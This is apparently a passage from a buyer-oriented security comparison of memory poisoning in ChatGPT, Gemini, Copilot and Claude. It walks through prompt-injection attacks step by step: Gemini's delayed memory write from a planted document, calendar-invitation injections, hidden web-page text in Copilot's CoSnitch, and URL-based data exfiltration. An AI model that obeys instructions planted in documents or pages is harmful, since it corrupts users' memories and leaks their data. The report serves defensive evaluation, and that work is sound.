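The public evidence on write blocks is unfavorable to ChatGPT. Rehberger planted memories through documents, images and web pages in 2024, and Tenable, which had no stake in his finding, later did so through a different browsing route. Tenable's result is close to grade four evidence that the protections of the GPT-4o period failed, although its post doesn't give the number of attempts. OpenAI's October 2026 help page describes no write block. We don't know whether the models of late 2026 would resist these attacks, and an old advisory containing the word "unpatched" can't settle that without a new test.

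The write notice has better support than most vendor claims, because both Rehberger and Tenable saw "Memory updated" during successful attacks, but it appears too late to prevent the write. For the newer background system, OpenAI's help page explains how to review memories but describes no notice when one changes. Someone with a test account could check in an afternoon whether a notice appears.

Memory was on by default when Rehberger tested it in 2024 and when Tenable described it in 2025. OpenAI's October 2026 page does not state the default for personal accounts, so a buyer should open a new one to check.

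The evidence on removal is grade one and comes from OpenAI's own description of its controls. Any user can delete a saved note and see it disappear from the list, but outsiders would find it much harder to verify that the background system has also dropped what it inferred from that note. OpenAI warns that deletions and memory updates can take time to spread.

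## Gemini: what Google blocked and what it left open

Gemini had a block on sensitive tools about a year before it had memory, which puts Google ahead of anything publicly documented for ChatGPT. But the block lasted only one turn (a user's message and the assistant's reply). Johann Rehberger got a false note into Gemini's memory by planting an instruction that took effect only at the user's next message.

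### A block that lasts one turn

Rehberger found the block in November 2023 while testing Google Bard, as Gemini was then called. Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini* describes how planted instructions could trigger four of Bard's extensions (Google's name for tools that reach other services) in a single reply, including the ones for flights and hotels. The Workspace extension, which can open the user's email and documents, did not run. Rehberger concluded that Gemini withholds some tools in any turn where it reads untrusted content. He inferred this from Gemini's behavior while testing from outside, but it fits the results well. He wrote that other vendors had not yet adopted the approach.

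He also got around Google's block by sending an email that contained an instruction for Gemini to carry out at the user's next request. Gemini summarised the email without opening anything else. When he asked his next question, Gemini ran the Workspace extension and copied the text of a private document into the chat.

The harm was small at the time because Google had already blocked the use of images to send data out. Rehberger warned that the impact would be high if Google ever added an extension that could write. A year later, Google added memory, which Gemini could write to.

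### How the delayed write worked

In autumn 2024 Rehberger paid for a month of Gemini Advanced to try the new feature. The block appeared to cover the memory tool too, but Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* (February 2025) shows how he got around it.

1. The user uploads a document and asks for a summary. In the demonstration it was an ordinary text about Albert Einstein with instructions at the top.
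2. Gemini reads the document. A direct order to save a memory would normally fail here, because the block applies.
3. The instructions ask for something the block doesn't cover, which is extra text in the summary. This text tells Gemini to save certain facts if the user answers with one of a few common words. The summary then closes with a friendly offer to say more about Einstein.
4. The user replies.
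5. Gemini handles the reply as a new turn. The condition in its own earlier summary is now true, so it calls the memory tool.
6. The false facts go into saved info and come back later. Gemini recorded that Rehberger was 102 years old and thought the earth was flat, and it gave the false age when he asked.

The block failed because it checked when the call was made but not where the instruction came from. By the fifth step, the latest message was from the user, and the instruction planted in the document was now in Gemini's own response. The user didn't have to accept the offer, because "no" was also a trigger word.

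Gemini would be better protected if it tracked outside material for as long as that material stayed in the chat. Rehberger recommends this, much as he did for ChatGPT, and says that once such material enters the chat, the user should confirm every sensitive tool call and every new memory. People who upload a file and then talk about it for an hour would see more prompts, but memory prompts seem unlikely to be much of a burden because most chats contain little worth saving. The confirmation would also have to be a button outside the conversation, because if Gemini asked in the chat, an attacker could exploit the user's "yes" in the same way as before.

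### A low rating from Google

Rehberger reported the memory attack in December 2024, more than a year after he reported the underlying technique. Google assessed it as an abuse-related risk with low likelihood and low impact.

The abuse category matters as much as the scores. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* define an abuse risk as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. Under these rules, a security vulnerability requires a fix, whereas an abuse risk is often inherent to the feature, which should usually stay on, with protections against exploitation "at scale". A planted memory harms one person at a time, so it ranks low by that standard. The effect resembles that of OpenAI's 2024 decision to treat false memories as a model safety issue. In both cases, the vendor accepts that the behaviour is real but takes on no clear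 duty to fix it.

Rehberger reports Google's rating but not its reasons. The obvious argument for a low likelihood is that the victim has to open a hostile document and then keep chatting. Rehberger compares the attack to phishing, but he thinks getting someone to continue a conversation is "probably not that difficult". He says the impact on an individual can still be significant, because false information in memory may influence later decisions. He also expects the likelihood to rise as models handle longer texts, since a hidden instruction is harder to spot in a long reply.

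Gemini did notify users of memory writes, but only afterwards, as ChatGPT does. Rehberger describes a clear indicator that appears when the memory tool runs and links to the saved-info page, and he tells users to watch for it. His post doesn't say whether the notice was one of Google's reasons for the low rating. In the Einstein demonstration, the notice should have looked out of place, because the user had only answered a question about a physicist.

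The ticket said the product team might still fix the flaw, and Rehberger promised to update his post if that happened, but the post has no such update. Google has fixed at least one other flaw that it labeled as abuse. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* describes a leak of saved info through Gemini's browsing tool, which Google gave that label in April 2025 and later closed. As with ChatGPT in 2024, there is a documented fix for data leaving the assistant but none for the false note.

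Google's bug bounty for AI products may now treat such reports differently. According to the trade news site SecurityWeek, the programme covers attacks that lead to "persistent manipulation of a victim's AI environment", which seems to describe a planted memory. Google excludes "content-related issues" and wants users to report those through the product. A buyer could ask Google which description fits Rehberger's attack.

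### From a short list to a running profile

Users had the best chance of spotting a false entry at the start, in November 2024, when Saved info was a list of things they had typed in or told Gemini to remember. A planted note had to appear as its own line on that page, where a user who looked could read and delete it.

On 13 February 2025, Google let Gemini draw on Gemini Advanced subscribers' old conversations as well (Citron, 2025, *Reference past chats for more tailored help with Gemini Advanced*). As with ChatGPT's past chats, a poisoned summary could then return without appearing on the saved-info page. The user might get a hint, because *Gemini Advanced can now recall and use your past chats* (9to5Google, 2025) quotes Google as saying that responses "may indicate" the use of past chats.

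The bigger change came in August 2025, when Gemini began to pick up details and preferences from past chats without being asked. Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* confirms that the setting was on by default. According to 9to5Google (2025), a "Personal context" page replaced "Saved info" in the menu, but the old list was still available and past chats had a separate switch. The rollout began with Gemini 2.5 Pro in some countries, with the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland to follow.

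In a statement quoted in ChannelNews' *Google’s Gemini Gingerly Rolls Out Better Memory*, a Google spokesperson stressed that users could turn the feature on and off at any time. That setting lets people refuse the whole feature, but it doesn't show them what Gemini has concluded about them. People who had never asked Gemini to remember anything also had little reason to check.

In February 2026 Google began extending past-chat memory to free users around the world. 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Past Chats’ personalization to free users* (2026) notes that users can ask Gemini in a follow-up whether it used past chats. This is a weak check because Gemini generates that answer too, and a planted note that influenced the first response may still be in its context. Google's announcement for Canada, *Use past chats to get more personalized responses*, again describes the setting as on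 by default.

Other additions created more possible sources of false claims. Personal Intelligence draws on Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube if the user connects them, and Gemini Live, the voice mode, gained access to memory by June 2026. Users can also import a profile from another assistant. According to Google's *Make the switch*, the user pastes a prompt from Google into the other assistant, then pastes the resulting summary into Gemini, which saves the details. If that summary included a false note from the old assistant, the user would be the one pasting it in, so a block that looks for untrusted content might not stop it.

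In November 2026, Google restored some visibility into what Gemini remembers with a page called Memory summary. It sorts memories into categories such as work, relationships and interests, and lets users edit or delete the details. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*, reports that Google officially limited the page to adults in the US with a paid plan who use English and have turned on both Memory and Keep Activity, the setting that saves chats to the account. In her test, the page also worked on a free account outside the US in desktop and mobile browsers, but was missing from the mobile app.

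Memory summary is better than nothing, but a small planted preference for one supplier might not appear in it, since Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you* describes a list of the "major details". The page also keeps a dated history of changes, which Engadget mentions in connection with the user's own edits. If the history also records what Gemini adds by itself, it would be the closest thing to a log of writes that an ordinary Gemini user has. Anyone with an account could check by mentioning a new hobby and looking at the page a few days later.

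The plain list from 2024 seems harder to find now. Oberoi (2026), in *Google is building a home for everything you've asked Gemini to remember*, found an unfinished "Remembered items" page in the app on 26 October 2026, meant for text and images that users explicitly ask Gemini to keep. He suggests that until the page ships, the easiest way to see those items is to ask Gemini.

### Temporary chats and the saved-info label

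Google introduced temporary chats alongside automatic memory in August 2025. They don't appear in the user's chat history, and Google saves them for only 72 hours, according to ChannelNews. Android Authority's *New Gemini features will give the chatbot a better memory* (2025) reports that they also stay out of Gemini's memory and training data, so a hostile document opened in one should leave nothing in either. This doesn't establish whether a note planted in memory earlier can influence a temporary chat, as it can in ChatGPT unless the user opts out.

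The user also has to suspect the document beforehand, and Rehberger's looked like an ordinary text about Einstein. A useful test would be whether Gemini refuses an explicit request to remember something in a temporary chat, since his attack produced that kind of call.

In regular chats, when Gemini uses saved info, "Your saved info" usually appears under "Sources and related content" at the bottom of the answer, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, an undated help page whose menu names predate those of late 2026. Google warns on the same page that Gemini may display the label incorrectly, so a user can't be sure from the label or its absence whether memory shaped the answer. Even a correct label shows only that saved info played a part, and the user still has to go through the entries to find the false one.

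According to the page, Gemini also refuses to save information that may violate Google's terms of service. This filter would not block a false age or a favourite accounting package.

### Calendar invitations with instructions in the title

An outsider can also get text into Gemini's context without having the user upload a document. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) did this with calendar invitations in *Invitation Is All You Need!*. The attacker needs only the victim's email address to send an invitation with instructions in its title. Depending on the victim's settings, the event may be added to the calendar automatically. The title then enters the chat when the user asks Gemini about upcoming events.

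Google had designed Gemini to contain such attacks. A central model, the orchestrator, plans the work and calls specialised agents for the calendar, email or smart-home devices. Agents can't call one another, and each keeps its own context private. But each agent returns its output to the orchestrator, and that output included the poisoned title, much as SearchGPT's summaries carried instructions to ChatGPT. Many of the attacks again used delayed tool invocation, this time with different tools. The instructions took effect only after the user said something like "thanks", and the orchestrator then called another agent.

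Using their own accounts, the researchers got Gemini to open a window, switch on a boiler, delete calendar events, start a Zoom video stream and send six meeting titles to an outside server. They list 14 attack scenarios across the web app, the mobile app and Google Assistant.

The study adds less on memory than its list of threats suggests. It distinguishes poisoning one session's context from lasting poisoning of saved info, and all its new demonstrations depend on the first. The researchers count lasting memory poisoning among their 14 scenarios, but they cite Rehberger's post for it and didn't demonstrate it themselves. An invitation that writes a memory is still plausible, since delayed tool calls worked on home appliances.

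However, an attack through a calendar invitation may not need to write to memory. The invitation stays in the calendar, so Gemini would presumably read its title again each time the user asked about that week, and no memory page would list the invitation.

The paper's risk scores should be read with some caution. Nassi and colleagues rate likelihood as the average of six factors, each scored from 0 to 3: equipment, expertise, window of opportunity, knowledge of the target, preparation time and user interaction. A typical attack, as they describe it, scores 2.5, just above the 2.4 threshold for "very likely". They combine likelihood with the worst of four kinds of impact and report that 73% of the threats carry high to critical risk, but 10 of the 14 threats they list, or 71%, fall in that range.

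The researchers rate the risk of memory poisoning as "low", apparently by mistake. Their text describes the impact as minor, but their summary table lists it as negligible. Under their own matrix, a very likely attack with minor impact is a medium risk, the same score they give spam. Neither rating accounts for how long the harm lasts. The researchers also consider the attack "very likely", while Google rates its likelihood as "low". They may be measuring different things, since the researchers score how easy the attack is to mount, while Google's abuse rules focus on exploitation at scale.

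The paper's most useful proposal for memory is a policy that stops Gemini from updating saved info after it has used any tool that brings in outside data. If the ban lasted for the rest of the chat and also covered uploaded files, it would stop Rehberger's attack however it was worded. The paper also suggests running the request a second time without the outside data and asking the user to confirm if the results differ. That could also catch a delayed write, but Gemini would have to do the work twice. The proposed limit on the number of tools per response would probably miss the attack, because its steps are spread over two responses. The paper estimates that the full set of defences would cut the likelihood to "unlikely", but this is a forecast for its own proposals, not a retest of Gemini after Google's changes.

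Nassi and colleagues reported their findings on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. Its statement, which the paper prints in full, lists these defences:

- wider use of confirmations, so that the user must approve risky operations involving Workspace data, several applications or devices;
- a classifier that filters malicious instructions out of content, along with other defences against injection;
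- better detection of suspicious links.

Google says it tested the changes internally by rerunning the original prompts and many variations, which is grade two evidence for the calendar attacks. Its statement calls the scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks on working accounts. More important for this comparison, Google doesn't explicitly include saving a memory among the operations that need approval. It may count a memory write as sensitive, but buyers can't tell from the statement.

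*Weaponizing Calendar Invites*, from the security company Miggo, describes another calendar attack, which used an event's description field and targeted the user's calendar data rather than Gemini's memory.

### How Gemini answers four of the nine questions

| Question | Answer for Gemini | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Can untrusted content trigger a write? | Generally not in the turn when Gemini reads it. A delayed instruction could trigger a write in a later turn in the 2025 demonstration. | Rehberger observed both the block and the way round it. Embrace The Red records no fix, so the evidence doesn't reach grade two. |
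| Does the user find out at the time? | Yes, when Gemini calls the memory tool. For details that it picks up automatically, the answer is unknown. | Rehberger saw the notice during his attack. |
| Is memory on by default? | Yes for past-chat memory, and in November 2026 Keep Activity was also on by default for adults with personal accounts. | Grade one, and easy to check with a new account. |
| Can someone trace and remove an entry? | Users can edit and delete entries. The label on answers doesn't reliably show when Gemini used them. | Grade one. Keverenge saw the editing controls on a free account. |

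The case against a one-turn block is stronger than the first row suggests. Rehberger got past it by delaying the tool call, first with the Workspace extension in 2023 and then with memory a year later. Nassi and colleagues later used the same delay on other tools, which is close to an independent retest of the principle, though nobody outside Google has published a repeat of the memory attack. A buyer told that Gemini blocks sensitive tools should ask how long the block lasts once a document is in the chat.

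To remove a false entry, the user has to correct the summary and then delete the chat the detail came from. Turning Memory off stops Gemini from saving new facts, but Engadget notes that it doesn't delete those already saved. With Keep Activity off, new chats disappear after 72 hours and Gemini can't build memories from them. On work and school accounts, the organisation's administrator controls the activity settings.

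## Copilot: two products, two memory systems and repeated fixes

Microsoft uses the Copilot name for two assistants with separate memory tools, and researchers have planted false notes in both. Microsoft 365 Copilot works inside an organisation's Office programs and can read its email, Teams chats and SharePoint files. Consumer Copilot, or Copilot Personal, runs on a public website and in the Edge browser. Microsoft reported fixing the first memory flaws in both products in December 2025. In August 2026 it patched a group of flaws in consumer Copilot, including one that let a web page write to memory.

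### Separate tools and separate flaw records

The clearest sign that the two products have separate memory systems is that their models call different tools. Johann Rehberger reports in Embrace The Red that he found a memory tool named record_memory in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Consumer Copilot has three tools for what Microsoft calls durable facts: memory_durable_fact, memory_search_durable_facts and memory_force_delete_durable_fact. Judging by their names, they save, look up and delete entries. A fix to one product's memory tool may not carry over to the other, so a buyer should ask about each separately.

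Anyone searching the public catalogue of software flaws for memory poisoning in Copilot would probably miss the relevant entry. Rehberger's write-up covers both assistants under one number, CVE-2026-24299, but the catalogue entry, MITRE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), lists only Microsoft 365 Copilot. It describes a leak of information and doesn't mention memory. Microsoft, which assigned the number, scored the flaw 5.3 out of 10 and rated its effect on integrity as "none". An outsider who changes what an assistant stores about a user damages the integrity of that user's data, so the rating makes sense only if it leaves out the memory attack.

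The division between the two products may also be changing. Notebookcheck says Microsoft recently merged the consumer Copilot app with "the subscription tier", but doesn't explain how the merger affected memory.

### Planted documents in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Rehberger learned that Microsoft 365 Copilot had memory when a new memory tool appeared in its tool list sometime in 2025. He found that the assistant saved memories without asking the user first, even when the request came from a document.

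In one test the document supplied a false age, a false home town and a preference for replies in Mandarin Chinese. In later conversations Copilot answered English questions in Mandarin, which showed that a planted note could work as a standing instruction. Memory is meant to store language preferences, so a filter that looks for malicious content would be unlikely to flag one.

The document's instruction to save these notes was unconditional, which suggests that Microsoft 365 Copilot had no equivalent of the block Gemini applies in the turn when it reads outside content, though Rehberger doesn't make this comparison himself. He did use delayed tool invocation in another test, again with a biography of Albert Einstein and a trigger in the user's next reply. The delay had been necessary to get past Gemini's block, while in Copilot, Rehberger says, it got past the model's guardrails and made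 the attack more reliable.

The note from the Einstein document told Copilot to use a flaw in its HTML preview to leak any password or code the user later pasted into a chat. Because the instruction was in memory, it applied to new conversations until someone removed it.

Documents could also delete memories, including the user's real preferences. Without audit entries for memory, a security team would have had no log of the deletion.

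The user's only sign of a memory write was the small "Memory updated" line. Rehberger calls the write in the Einstein attack silent but doesn't specify whether the line appeared, so he may mean only that Copilot didn't ask permission.

### Durable facts in consumer Copilot

Rehberger repeated the exercise on consumer Copilot and found the same weakness. In two demonstrations, an uploaded file caused the assistant to save facts to long-term memory. He doesn't report testing deletion, although the product has a tool for deleting memories.

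He also doesn't claim to have combined a planted memory with continuing data theft in consumer Copilot, the way he did in Microsoft 365 Copilot. His leak through Edge depended on a navigation tool that Microsoft added in late 2025. He had reported the memory flaw in October, and Microsoft may have fixed it before adding the tool. The demonstrated harm from planted notes was therefore false memories in consumer Copilot, but it included stolen secrets in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

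### What Microsoft probably changed in December 2025

Microsoft reported the memory flaws in both products fixed on 6 December 2025, five to nine weeks after Rehberger's October reports. He doesn't say exactly when he sent them.

He thinks the fix "likely means" more training to make the model robust, plus blocking of suspicious content before the model processes it. This is an inference, since he reports no technical explanation from Microsoft. His failed retest of the Edge leak is only indirect support, because it didn't test a write to memory. Microsoft told him that it had once reproduced that attack but no longer could, which he took as a sign of added guardrails and input filtering.

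Microsoft could also have changed the software to refuse memory writes while a document is in the chat. If an old test document stops working, an outside tester can't easily tell whether a filter or a write block stopped it, but only a write block would reliably stop a new one. Microsoft could settle the question by stating when the memory tool is available, but Rehberger's account includes no such statement.

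### CoSnitch, step by step

The data security company Varonis reported the next memory flaw. Its *CoSnitch* (2026) describes three flaws in consumer Copilot: a link could run its prompt as soon as the page loaded, data could be stolen from connected accounts, and summarising a web page could trigger a memory write.

The researchers found the link by questioning Copilot. They first asked how a prompt might run without any action from the user, and Copilot said this was impossible. They used each refusal to form another question about page loading and web addresses. In one refusal, Copilot named an undocumented setting for the address and the protections that were supposed to have disabled it. Language models can invent technical details, so the researchers tested the answer by building the link, which worked.

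An ordinary prefilled-prompt link to Copilot put text in the input box, but the user still had to press Enter to send it. The extra setting sent the prompt automatically. The prompt ran in the victim's logged-in session with the same powers as one the victim had typed, and it finished even if the victim closed the tab as soon as it loaded.

To steal data, the prompt used connectors to services such as Gmail, Google Drive and a calendar. In one test, Copilot retrieved an email that contained a password in plain text. The prompt then told Copilot to put what it had found into a web address and summarise the page there. When Copilot requested the page, the researchers' server recorded the address, including the stolen text. The researchers could first convert the text to base64, which rewrites data in a limited set of characters, to help it get past filters that look for passwords. The request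 looked like a routine Copilot page fetch in network monitoring.

Copilot had permission to read the mailbox because the user had connected it. The faulty assumption was that a request to use the connector always came from the user.

The memory attack worked differently:

1. An outsider publishes a web page with an ordinary article and a hidden instruction, for example in tiny white type.
2. The user asks Copilot to summarise the page.
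3. Copilot fetches the page's full code, including text that a human reader can't see.
4. The model treats the hidden text as an instruction and calls its memory function.
5. The user gets a plausible summary, and Copilot uses the new note in later conversations.

This required no special link and no second reply from the user. Varonis sums up CoSnitch as three vulnerabilities and one click, but in the memory demonstration the victim made a normal request for a summary, so disabling the self-running link would not have prevented this attack.

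The link could presumably have planted memories too. Varonis lists this among the things a self-running prompt could do, but says its research on the link focused on data theft.

Planted notes survived changing the password, closing all sessions and re-enrolling the user's device, because Copilot stores them with the account and none of those measures changes the account's memory. A company can therefore follow its usual procedure for a compromised account and still leave the attacker's instruction in place. In one of Varonis's examples, the researchers got Copilot to describe a known software vulnerability as posing no risk. An employee who relied on that answer might put off an urgent update.

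Varonis calls the memory permanent, meaning that notes stay until the user deletes them. It also reports that the write leaves no log entry that security software would flag, so the only record is the user's own memory page. Its account of the attack doesn't mention a "Memory updated" notice. This doesn't establish that consumer Copilot never shows one, since the researchers may not have thought it worth reporting.

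### Which Copilot, and was there a fix in February?

Secondary accounts of CoSnitch differ on which Copilot product the flaw affected. United Nations University says it affected only Copilot Personal. Techzine's *Copilot reveals how it got hacked* names Microsoft 365 Copilot, and *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection*, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, names both.

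CoSnitch affected the consumer version of Copilot. Varonis identifies the product as Copilot Personal, and Microsoft's advisory for the flaw, CVE-2026-24301, lists only "Copilot Web". These labels don't match exactly, but Microsoft had used the name Microsoft 365 Copilot for CVE-2026-24299 and would presumably have used it again if the workplace product had been affected. The two products are easy to confuse here because Varonis had also published attacks on both, as The Next Web reported (Reprompt on Copilot Personal and SearchLeak on Microsoft 365 Copilot). Varonis also presents CoSnitch as a danger to enterprises, because employees may connect accounts holding work data to the consumer assistant.

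The date of the fix is less clear. Techzine, citing Ars Technica, reports that Microsoft stopped links from placing text directly in Copilot's input box in February 2026 and made more extensive repairs in August. Fame Systems also mentions a quiet partial fix in February. In *Microsoft patches a Copilot flaw that let one click steal your data*, Kantra (2026) calls the August patch the "final fix", which is consistent with an earlier one.

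Neither Varonis nor Microsoft's advisory mentions anything in February. Varonis says it reported CoSnitch in December 2025 (Techzine has November) and that Microsoft shipped patches on 18 August 2026. Microsoft published the only version of its advisory the same day. In it, Microsoft calls the flaw already "fully mitigated" but doesn't say when the work began. A partial fix in February is possible, but neither company has confirmed it. If Techzine's description is accurate, the February change affected the link and would not have stopped an attack through a web page that the user asked Copilot to summarise.

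For comparing vendors, the dates to use are December 2025 and 18 August 2026, an interval of about eight months.

Microsoft rated the flaw critical and scored it 8.8, with a high impact on both integrity and confidentiality. But the advisory classifies the result as information disclosure and doesn't mention memory, so the evidence that Microsoft fixed the memory write is Varonis's statement that patches had shipped. This is grade two evidence because Varonis doesn't report repeating the attack afterwards.

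How Microsoft fixed the flaw is also unknown. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* speculates that Microsoft told Copilot to stop explaining its own guardrails. That alone wouldn't have stopped anyone who already knew the setting from using it, so if the flaw is fully mitigated, Microsoft must have changed something else too. The advisory credits three finders, one at Varonis, one at Microsoft and one with no stated employer. It doesn't say who found which part, but stopping Copilot's explanations would have been a weak defence against a flaw that several people could find.

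### The February statement and the August patch

Microsoft said in its post on promotional memory links that in multiple cases earlier behaviours could no longer be reproduced. It made this statement in the same month as the disputed partial fix, after Varonis had sent its CoSnitch report and six months before the patch.

Microsoft's statement is consistent with the later patch, because it referred only to "multiple cases" and didn't specify which Copilot it meant. The promotional links put an instruction in the prompt, whereas the CoSnitch memory write began with hidden text on a page, so these may have been different flaws with different repairs.

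But if the August patch covered the memory write, as Varonis's account implies, Microsoft could truthfully say that earlier attacks had stopped working while a web page could still write to consumer Copilot's memory. A buyer reading the post in February had no way to know that.

If Techzine's account is correct, it would explain how both things could be true. Once Copilot stopped putting text from links into its input box, a promotional link would fail even if the model would still have saved the text to memory. A tester would record that the old behaviour had gone, but the memory tool would be as exposed to web pages as before.

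Microsoft reported Rehberger's consumer memory flaw fixed on 6 December. That month, Varonis reported another route into the same product's memory, using a web page where Rehberger had used an uploaded file. Varonis doesn't say whether it tested before or after 6 December. If it tested afterwards, the fix was too narrow to protect the product's memory from outside content in general.

### Microsoft's four safeguards

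Microsoft's February post lists four safeguards against injected instructions for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Azure AI, the company's services for developers. For consumer Copilot, the post gives only a general assurance that Microsoft has deployed mitigations and continues to deploy them. The table uses the stages of the poisoned write described at the start, from reading the content (1) to a changed answer or action (7).

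| Safeguard | What Microsoft says it does | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt filtering | Detects and blocks known injection patterns | 1, reading the content |
| Content separation | Distinguishes the user's instructions from outside content | 1, with an effect on 2, the model's decision to save |
| Memory controls | Let users see and manage stored memories | 5, storage, and 6, recall, if the user turns memory off |
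| Continuous monitoring | Detects new attack patterns | None directly; it can improve the filters at 1 |

A filter for known patterns can miss new wording, but Microsoft can extend it each time someone reports a new document, which is consistent with the repeated fixes.

Content separation is more ambitious, because it would help with wording nobody has seen before. Varonis describes how, without it, consumer Copilot passed a page's visible article and hidden instructions to the model together, and the model acted on both. Even good separation would miss a link that submits a prompt automatically, because the prompt arrives as the user's own message.

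The memory controls help only after a note has been saved. Microsoft warns in its own post that users may not realise their assistant is compromised and, if they suspected it, wouldn't know how to check or fix it. Monitoring helps Microsoft and the next target, but when Microsoft discovers a new attack pattern through a user's assistant, that user may already have the note in memory.

None of the four safeguards clearly blocks writes at stage 3, and the list doesn't mention approval before a write. Microsoft may have such a control and not have described it, but a buyer has no published claim to test. The post also gives no introduction date for each safeguard, so it is unclear which of them Rehberger's documents got past in autumn 2025.

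### Five answers for each product

| Question | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Consumer Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Can untrusted content trigger a write? | Documents could in 2025. Microsoft reported a fix in December 2025 but has described no write block. Grade two. | Uploaded files could in 2025, and so could a web page in the flaw reported that December. Microsoft reported fixes for both. Grade two. |
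| Does the user find out at the time? | A small "Memory updated" line appeared after the write. Rehberger saw it in his tests. | Unknown. Neither Rehberger nor Varonis describes a notice. |
| Is memory on by default? | Yes, as Rehberger reported in 2026. | Not established. Anyone can check with a new account. |
| Can someone remove an entry? | Yes. Users could view and delete individual memories in February 2026. | Yes. Users could delete entries in the memory settings in August 2026. |
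| How long did reported flaws stay open? | About five to nine weeks for the memory writes. | About the same for uploaded files, and about eight months for CoSnitch. |

In February 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot users could view their saved memories under Settings > Chat > Copilot chat > Manage settings > Personalization > Saved memories, and turn the feature off on the same page. Six menu levels are a lot to navigate for someone with only a vague suspicion that something is wrong. Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to explain a doubtful recommendation and give references. This may expose a crudely planted memory, but it has the same weakness as asking Gemini whether it used past chats, so checking the list is better.

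Microsoft fixed CoSnitch on its own servers, and its advisory says that customers need take no action. That is true of the software, but stopping new writes doesn't remove old notes, and neither Microsoft nor Varonis describes a clean-up of existing memories. Few people are likely to have a note planted this way, since both companies report no known use of the attack outside research. Anyone who had consumer Copilot summarise unfamiliar pages before 18 August 2026 should still read through its saved memories once.

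## Claude: controls built in at launch, and the developer memory tool

Anthropic added memory to Claude in September 2025, 16 months after Johann Rehberger reported planting false notes in ChatGPT. The company included an off switch, a private chat mode and separate memory for each project, and presented these mainly as ways to protect privacy and keep work separate. Neither the launch announcement nor the November 2026 help page describes a control that stops content in a stranger's document from being saved to Claude's memory. Developers who build software on Claude get better tools for preventing this, but they also take on most of the responsibility for it.

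### What Anthropic shipped, and for whom

The main dates come from Anthropic's *Release notes*:

- 11 August 2025: Max, Team and Enterprise users could ask Claude to search their past chats.
- 11 September 2025: Team plans got memory, and Free, Pro, Max and Team users got incognito chats. Enterprise plans followed on 18 September.
- 23 October 2025: Max users got memory, with Pro users to follow over the next two weeks.
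- 2 March 2026: free users got memory.
- 10 July 2026: individual entries replaced a daily summary.
- 25 August 2026: users got an editable list of topics and a setting for sensitive subjects. Memory also began to work in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for longer tasks.

Anthropic didn't link any of these changes to a report of memory poisoning. Its launch post, *Bringing memory to teams*, recommends incognito chats for confidential strategy and sensitive brainstorming, and describes project memory as a way to keep client work apart from other conversations. Before extending memory to Pro and Max plans, Anthropic tested whether the feature could reinforce harmful patterns, make Claude too accommodating or help people bypass its safeguards. It adjusted memory after these tests, but the post doesn't mention notes planted by outsiders.

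The default has changed since launch. VentureBeat described the original feature as opt-in, in contrast to ChatGPT and Gemini. Pro and Max users still had to enable memory themselves in October 2025. By August 2026 it was on by default for Free, Pro and Max users, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. The November 2026 help page adds Ultra, a newer plan, to that list. An opt-in default protects only people who never turn memory on, and Anthropic gave up that protection as it opened the feature to more users.

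### From a daily summary to topics saved during the chat

Under the older design, Claude's daily summary went into every new conversation outside projects. A false claim from a web page would enter the summary if it seemed worth keeping when the summary ran. The user had up to a day to delete the suspicious chat before then. Deleting it later also worked, because Anthropic removed deleted conversations from the summary within 24 hours.

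Users could also tell Claude to remember something, and the edit applied to their next conversation without waiting for the daily update. Rehberger's attack on Claude, described below, used this method. Anthropic doesn't specify whether deleting the chat also removed an edit made this way.

A planted note saved as a topic during the chat can influence an answer in the next conversation, minutes later. The user can also find it sooner, because every topic appears in the settings as a short file that they can read, edit or delete. A user who checks these files should be able to spot a false supplier preference more easily than in a summary of months of work.

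Deleting the chat no longer removes the note, though anyone used to the older design may assume that it does.

Saving during the chat gives Anthropic a clear moment to block or announce a write, but the help page doesn't describe it doing either for ordinary topics.

The move between designs could also have removed old planted notes, or led users to restore them. In August 2026 Anthropic told users who thought Claude had forgotten something to export their old memory and paste it into Claude. The export was available until 9 September. Anyone who pasted the whole export without reading it could have restored a false note along with the missing details.

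### What each control does about a planted note

The table describes the chat product as of November 2026. The last column is an inference from Anthropic's description of each control.

| Control | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Memory off for one chat | Claude doesn't use memory, add to it or search past chats | The chat stays in the history, where a later search can find it |
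| Incognito chat | Keeps the chat out of memory, history and search | The user has to choose it beforehand, and it isn't available inside projects |
| Project memory | Claude saves new notes to the project | Claude can also use them outside the project unless the user separates the two |
| Pause | Claude stops using and adding memories but keeps those it has | A planted note returns when the user resumes memory |
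| Reset | Permanently deletes all memories, including those in projects | Real notes go too, and old chats remain searchable |
| Categories never saved | Excludes government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history and immigration status | Most false facts and preferences fall outside these categories |

For a document the user doesn't trust, incognito chat is safer than turning memory off for one chat. Turning memory off prevents a new note, but Claude can still find the text later if a user on a paid plan asks it to search past conversations. Both controls depend on the user suspecting the document before sending the first message. Neither turns on automatically when Claude reads a stranger's text, so neither counts as a write block in this comparison.

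Incognito mode should also keep existing planted notes out of the answer. Anthropic says in its launch post that these chats neither use memory nor add to it, and TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* (2026) gives the same description. This is stricter than ChatGPT's temporary chat, which can use old notes unless the user opts out. The evidence is grade one, but anyone can test this by saving an unusual preference and seeing whether it affects an incognito chat.

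Claude's projects now keep memory less separate than they did originally. In September 2025 Anthropic gave each project its own memory and called the separation a safety guardrail. By November 2026 Claude combined a project's memory with the user's general memory, and could use project notes in chats outside the project if memory was on for the account. To restore the original separation, the user has to turn off "Use account memory" on the project's page. Someone who uses a project to contain unfamiliar documents should change this setting first.

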